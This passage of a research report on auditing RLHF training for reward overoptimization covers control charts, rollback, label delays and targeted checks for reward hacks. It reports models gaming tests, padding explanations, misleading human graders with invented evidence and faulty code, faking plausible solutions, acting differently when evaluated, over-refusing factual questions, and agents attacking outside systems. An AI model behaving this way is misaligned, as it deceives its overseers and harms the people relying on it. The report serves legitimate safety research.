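Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and its advantage was clearest at KL values between 50 and 200. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of constant size from all rounds, was somewhat worse. Averaging the scores of successive proxies was no better than using the latest one when the proxies were small, but with larger proxies it did nearly as well as pooling all the data.

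The starting point for each round matters most for rollback. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy, the model overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the outputs losing variety after prolonged training. Runs that started from a blend of the latest policy's weights and its own starting weights improved steadily on average, but those with the worst overoptimization did not recover.

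This suggests having people compare outputs from the damaged checkpoint, since they contain the errors that the proxy rewards, and then restarting training from a model that has not learned to exploit those errors. Wolf and colleagues did not test returning to an intermediate checkpoint, such as 16, which would save computation but might keep the beginnings of the shortcut. Their rounds also lasted a fixed 6,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show what an audit alarm would have added.

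The retrained proxy needs audits too. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again once the KL divergence became large, even though the averages were closer than before.

### The best audit score is too high

If a developer returns to the checkpoint with the highest audit score, it will usually turn out to be worse than it scored, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be one raised by chance.

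Suppose 20 healthy checkpoints all have a true win rate of 0.60, and each has an audit of 100 labels. The highest of the 20 audited win rates will average about

0.60 + 1.87 × 0.049 ≈ 0.69,

where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 independent standard normal values. A new audit of the same checkpoint would average 0.60, which the developer could mistake for a sudden loss of nine points. With 400 labels per audit, the excess would be half as large.

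Choosing a checkpoint by its audit score can also select a damaged one. In the nine invented audits, the two highest scores are 62 wins at checkpoint 21 and 61 at checkpoint 23, where the true win rates have already dropped to 0.59 and 0.57. It is safer to choose the checkpoint based on the range of possible onsets rather than its score, and then estimate its quality from new labels. An audit of 400 outputs gives a 95% interval of about ±5 percentage points.

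### Reusing audit labels

The same problem arises when a developer uses one set of labels both to choose a repair and to judge it. Suppose five attempted repairs all leave the true win rate at 0.51, and the developer audits each with 100 labels. The highest of the five measured win rates will average about 0.57, an apparent recovery of six points. The developer can use these labels to choose a repair, but needs a new audit to find out whether it worked.

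Labels that go into training lose their value as evidence even faster. A reward model trained on audit comparisons can memorise them, including the graders' mistakes. A retrained proxy that matched 95% of the audit labels, on a task where people agree with one another only about 77% of the time, would probably have memorised those labels rather than learned what people prefer. A language model trained on the audit prompts may also improve on them more than on others. Wolf and colleagues avoided both problems by evaluating every round on 2,000 prompts kept out of training.

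A developer can reuse old audit labels as training data once the decisions that depend on them are final, provided those labels never return to the audit set and new audits draw different prompts. If each audit uses new random outputs, a test that allows repeated looks at the data remains valid even after the developer changes the training in response to earlier audits, because the next labels are still unpredictable.

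### Restarting the chart

After a correction, the auditor has to choose a new starting value and baseline for the chart. *A CUSUM approach to the detection of copy-number neutral loss of heterozygosity* (2017), which scans genetic data for altered regions, restarts the CUSUM at the estimated change and uses the changed distribution as the new baseline, so the chart can then detect where the altered region ends. In a training run, this would make the degraded win rate of about 0.51 the baseline, and the chart would no longer flag it as a problem.

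If the developer returns to checkpoint 16, the auditor should keep the old baseline of 0.60 if a new audit of that checkpoint supports it. The series should no longer include results from the abandoned checkpoints, 17 to 29. If training instead restarts from the original model, quality will begin lower and should rise, so the healthy part of the first run can be used as the expected curve.

A new proxy has its own scale, so a chart of the proxy–gold gap needs a new baseline. Until several audits have established one, the chart cannot detect an early relapse. The win rate against a fixed reference needs no new baseline, because neither the reference nor the grading depends on the proxy.

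Repeating part of a run also adds audits, and each one adds to the risk of a false alarm. A run that goes back from checkpoint 29 to 16 and then continues to 40 has 53 audits in total. To keep the risk below 5%, an e-detector planned for one such rollback needs a limit of 1,060 instead of 800, which takes only about 4% more evidence. If the auditor instead starts a new 5% test after an unplanned rollback, the combined risk can reach 10%.

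The head start described earlier is useful when restarting the CUSUM, because the repair may have failed. If the win rate immediately fell back to 0.51 and each audit measured exactly that rate, the head start would move the alarm from the fourth audit to the second. For a new decline of 0.01 per checkpoint, it would move the alarm from the ninth audit to the eighth.

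## Can audits catch drift before much more optimization has happened?

After an alarm, a developer can roll back the model and retrain the proxy, repeating this cycle throughout training. This suggests an answer to Goodhart's law. A fixed proxy becomes misleading because the model keeps optimizing against it, but if developers keep correcting the proxy, the model optimizes against each version for only a limited time. Some developers already work this way. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and the Llama models among the systems built with repeated rounds of RLHF.

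The argument rests on a simple bound. Suppose quality falls by δ per checkpoint, the m-th audit after the onset triggers the alarm, and its labels take another L checkpoints to arrive. The loss when training stops is then

δ(m + L).

In the running example, m is about 9, so the loss is about nine percentage points, plus one for each checkpoint spent waiting. The loss doesn't depend on how high the proxy score would have climbed. If the corrected proxy has a new flaw, the same bound applies to the next cycle.

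Auditing works only if graders can recognise the failure, the audited sample contains it, labels arrive quickly relative to the pace of training, and the developer can undo the harm done before the alarm.

### Audits that correct the reward

Audits need some outside judgment to detect drift. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied training in which an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers. They proved that the prompts, answers, rewards and model parameters recorded during training look statistically the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, so no analysis of that record alone can tell the two cases apart. The log-searching agents described earlier could find shortcuts because they used their own knowledge of what a good answer looks like.

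Moya and colleagues also trained a small model to replace digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When audits checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and training steered the model away from the errors, 95.2% of test answers were correct. However, the model often used the easy hack of copying the hint, so even a partial audit found many examples. The theoretical guarantee assumes that audits cover every hack the model produces.

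Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, asked how to use a limited number of reliable checks. In their LeetCode programming task, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A response earned 3.5 points for passing a test that the model could trick, or 0.5 if it compiled but failed. Training reinforced the responses that scored above their group's average. The method ran a stronger test on some of the passing responses and changed the reward of any hack it caught.

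A hack gains most when few other responses in its group pass. If k of K responses pass, each passing response scores above the group average by

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

standard deviations. With 16 responses, this is 3.75 when one passes, 0.97 when eight pass and 0.25 when fifteen pass. The method therefore checks the groups with the fewest passes first. It gives a caught hack −2.5 points, which is as far below the failing score as 3.5 is above it. If every pass in a group is a hack, this exactly reverses the push towards hacking. Giving the hacks the ordinary failing score would only remove the push.

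The runs started with about 24% hacks and lasted 40 steps. With enough strong checks for a third of the passing responses, the results were:

| Responses checked | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Individual passes at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Near zero |

The targeted checks removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps in all three seeds. They also used about half as many labels as random checks, because fewer passes needed checking once the hacks disappeared. In a second environment, the arithmetic task Countdown-Code, hacking ended at 0.08% with targeted checks and 50% with random groups. On LeetCode, checking a fifth of the passes was also enough, but checking a tenth left hacking at 40–45% unless Li and colleagues roughly tripled the correction.

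Random checks also suppressed hacking on Countdown-Code when each caught hack received a larger penalty to make up for those the audit missed. But the final models' test accuracy was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with targeted checks.

Li and colleagues note that the strong check needed so few resources in both environments that they limited its use by choice, and they assumed it was reliable. Its results arrived before the next training step, so no further optimization happened while an audit was pending. One design with the same budget used about 1,500 checks in 40 steps on Countdown-Code. If a person needed ten minutes for each check, each training step would require more than six hours of human work on average.

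In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested audits on general instructions, with two reward models providing the gold scores. They audited a random share of the training outputs, replaced the proxy reward with the gold score, and penalized outputs whose proxy reward had far exceeded it. When they audited 20% of outputs with small penalties, LLM judges preferred the final model to the starting one in 71.4% of comparisons. Auditing 2% with penalties ten times as large gave 67.2%, hardly better than the 66.6% without audits, perhaps partly because a few very large penalties made training noisier.

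Correcting the reward this way takes far more labels than monitoring. Each run produced about 307,000 outputs, so auditing 20% of them took about 61,000 gold labels, compared with 4,000 for the whole running example. Getting 61,000 labels from people would cost about $5,100 at the crowd workers' rate or $980,000 at the lawyers' rate.

The same experiments suggest that a late alarm may reduce average quality only slightly when a KL penalty limits how far the model moves. In the unaudited runs, 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Yet the gold score levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

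### How quickly do labels return?

Small models can train through hundreds of steps in a day. Deng and colleagues ran more than 75,000 steps in about 9,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on eight GPUs would complete about 67 steps an hour, or 1,600 a day. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) completed 15 runs of 150 steps in about 30 hours on one laptop, or about 75 steps an hour. The planted shortcuts described earlier took hold between steps 68 and 478. At 67 steps an hour, that would be about one to seven hours into a run.

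Reflection AI collected its human labels every two weeks, or every 22,400 steps at the same speed. Larger models usually take longer per step, so a frontier run would complete fewer steps between collections. Grading can take much less than two weeks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a program. At those rates, auditing 100 outputs would take 5 hours of work for answers and about 17 for programs.

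Suppose the running example has a checkpoint every 50 steps. At 67 steps an hour, that is one every 45 minutes over a 30-hour run. Keeping up would take seven graders working continuously at three minutes per output, or 23 at ten minutes. With fewer graders, the backlog would grow throughout the run.

If there are enough graders but training continues while they work, the audit of checkpoint 29 triggers the alarm at these points:

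| Time until labels return | Latest checkpoint at the alarm | True win rate there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 0.51 |
| 45 minutes | 30 | 0.50 |
| 3 hours | 33 | 0.47 |
| One day | 40 (run finished) | 0.40 |

Pausing training for each audit would prevent the extra loss, but waiting one day each time would stretch the 30-hour run to about six weeks. The developer could instead keep training and not use any checkpoint until its audit results are back. A one-day wait would then waste the last 11 checkpoints, or about eight hours of computation, but the developer could still return to a sound model.

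Developers' reports describe reviews too large for people to do alone. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a review of behaviour during reinforcement learning. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a similar section and another on automated monitoring of pilot use. The web page *Reward Hacking*, which summarises one of the company's assessments, reports that Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with tools that repeatedly summarise text. Reading 300,000 transcripts at three minutes each would take 15,000 hours.

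In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company is expanding a system of classifiers and automated investigators that track models' reasoning and tool use in real time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a compute overhead of 20%. Automated review removes most of the wait for human labels, but its verdicts are another proxy for human judgment, so people still have to check them.

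Faults can also go unnoticed for much longer than labels take to arrive. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. Because the fault was in the training process, grading final answers might not have revealed it.

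Repair may be slow even when the alarm is prompt. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Anthropic that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. If training continues until the repair is ready, L has to include the repair time too.

### Auditing the proxy before training

An audit before training avoids the wait for labels. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether such an audit can also predict damage. They trained a model to explain why a software policy allowed or blocked an action. The policies covered only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out the true reasons for every decision and score each explanation exactly.

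Before training, they gave each proxy pairs of explanations with known scores and measured its selection error, the chance that it preferred the worse one, with ties counting as half. The exact score before training was 0.731. Where the table has two final scores, they come from two seeds:

| What the proxy rewards | Selection error | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
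| Correct reasons, with similar features grouped together | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Including the true reasons, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Correct reasons, with 15% random errors in reading them | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Reasons sufficient to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Only the correct decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Except in the last row, proxies with larger selection errors had worse results. The proxy in the last row gave nearly every explanation the maximum score, so 137 of its 150 training steps had no effect. Training on the "sufficient reasons" proxy led the model to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6.

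For the same amount of ranking error reaching the model, proxies that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. An LLM judge ranked explanations well in the audit, and the model it trained finished at 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. Early in training, the judge's scores were well above the exact ones, which might have looked like the start of a divergence.

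When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings, the "sufficient reasons" proxy did damage in all ten runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. But it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, whereas the original damage averaged 0.218. Auditors can therefore use an audit before training to anticipate a particular kind of damage, but they can't yet estimate how large it will be. The test examples also included padded explanations from the start, and a weakness that nobody thought to include would not show up in the selection error.

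### Failures that graders approve

More labels do not help if graders can't see what is wrong. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people to judge answers to reading questions and ten students to judge programs. Models with about 7 billion parameters produced the answers and programs before and after RLHF. RLHF raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely improved. In one setting, people approved 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 41%. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators usually tried.

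A chart of the approval rate would have shown these models improving, and it could also miss a decline in correctness. Suppose graders approve every correct answer, and 60% of answers are correct before training. If they also approve 41% of wrong answers, the overall approval rate is 76%. If they later approve 65% of wrong answers, correctness could fall to about 32% without changing the overall approval rate.

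Giving graders more time might reveal more of the errors. The reference answers to the reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit. But extra time also increases L, so an auditor has to accept a slower audit to see the failure more clearly.

Long audit programmes may also tire graders. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that tired overseers may quickly approve anything fluent. If developers train on those approvals, the system can learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that discourage careful checking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help people judge a system they know is usually right, and a grader who has seen 20 healthy checkpoints is in the same position as those people.

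Some failures are clear only from the model's private reasoning. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, quotes a transcript from Anthropic's review in which Claude Opus 4 concluded that a theorem-proving task was impossible, but still produced a solution that looked reasonable on the surface. A model may also behave differently when it detects an evaluation.

### Failures outside the sample

In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, the average gold score hid large changes in how the models handled factual questions. Before training, one Llama model left 21% of these questions unanswered. After training against a Llama-based reward model, it left 98% unanswered and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The ordinary prompts seldom contained questions without an answer, so the researchers had to write special tests to measure how often models invented facts.

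A mean-based chart gives even less protection against a single very harmful act. If a model does something catastrophic once in 100,000 outputs, the 4,000 outputs audited in the running example would have about a 4% chance of including a case, but a million outputs in use would include about ten. Finding none among the 4,000 would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 1,300.

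Even if the audit finds the severe act, it counts as only one ordinary loss in the win rate. A shortfall of one win, 59 instead of 60, is less than the CUSUM's allowance of 2.45, so the sum would stay at zero. An auditor therefore needs a separate rule that stops training after one confirmed severe act, and a search that concentrates on situations where such an act is possible.

### Harm that a rollback cannot undo

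In experiments by Li and colleagues, targeted checks removed hacking even after it had reached a quarter of responses, so developers can reverse some hacking without going back to an earlier checkpoint. The repair does not always last, though. When the team checked only a tenth of the passes but used a much heavier penalty, hacking fell to about 2%, rose to 10%, and then reached 45% within ten more training steps. Models that continued from a damaged policy also relapsed in the iterated RLHF experiments described earlier.

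Restoring a saved checkpoint doesn't undo what the model has already done to the outside world. Deng and colleagues point to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as a sign that developers cannot close every loophole in advance. For agents with access to real systems, limits on what they can do during training matter more than a control chart that detects drift sooner.

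### Where critics and defenders disagree

Critics argue that the cycle can fail when people need it most. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), human approval does not show that work on hard-to-judge tasks is correct. An overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error, which could be catastrophic. More frequent audits would not help if they all contained the same error.

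Defenders can point to cases where developers found and corrected an unexpected failure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that OpenAI's evaluations had missed but appeared during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole task sequences, and then restored limited access. It concluded that this supported gradual deployment. Critics can reply that the planned evaluations had failed and that the correction depended on the first failures being survivable.

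Defenders also expect AI assistance to help graders keep up. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the results so far "promising but mixed". One AI critic found faults better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports debate, in which models argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge. It also cites a study of four oversight games in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

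Much of this disagreement is empirical. Researchers could measure whether assisted graders' errors grow with model capability, whether severe failures usually follow milder ones that an audit can catch, and whether large models drift slowly enough for human labels to arrive in time. This evidence would not settle how much irreversible harm is acceptable while developers learn from their mistakes, because that is a question of values.
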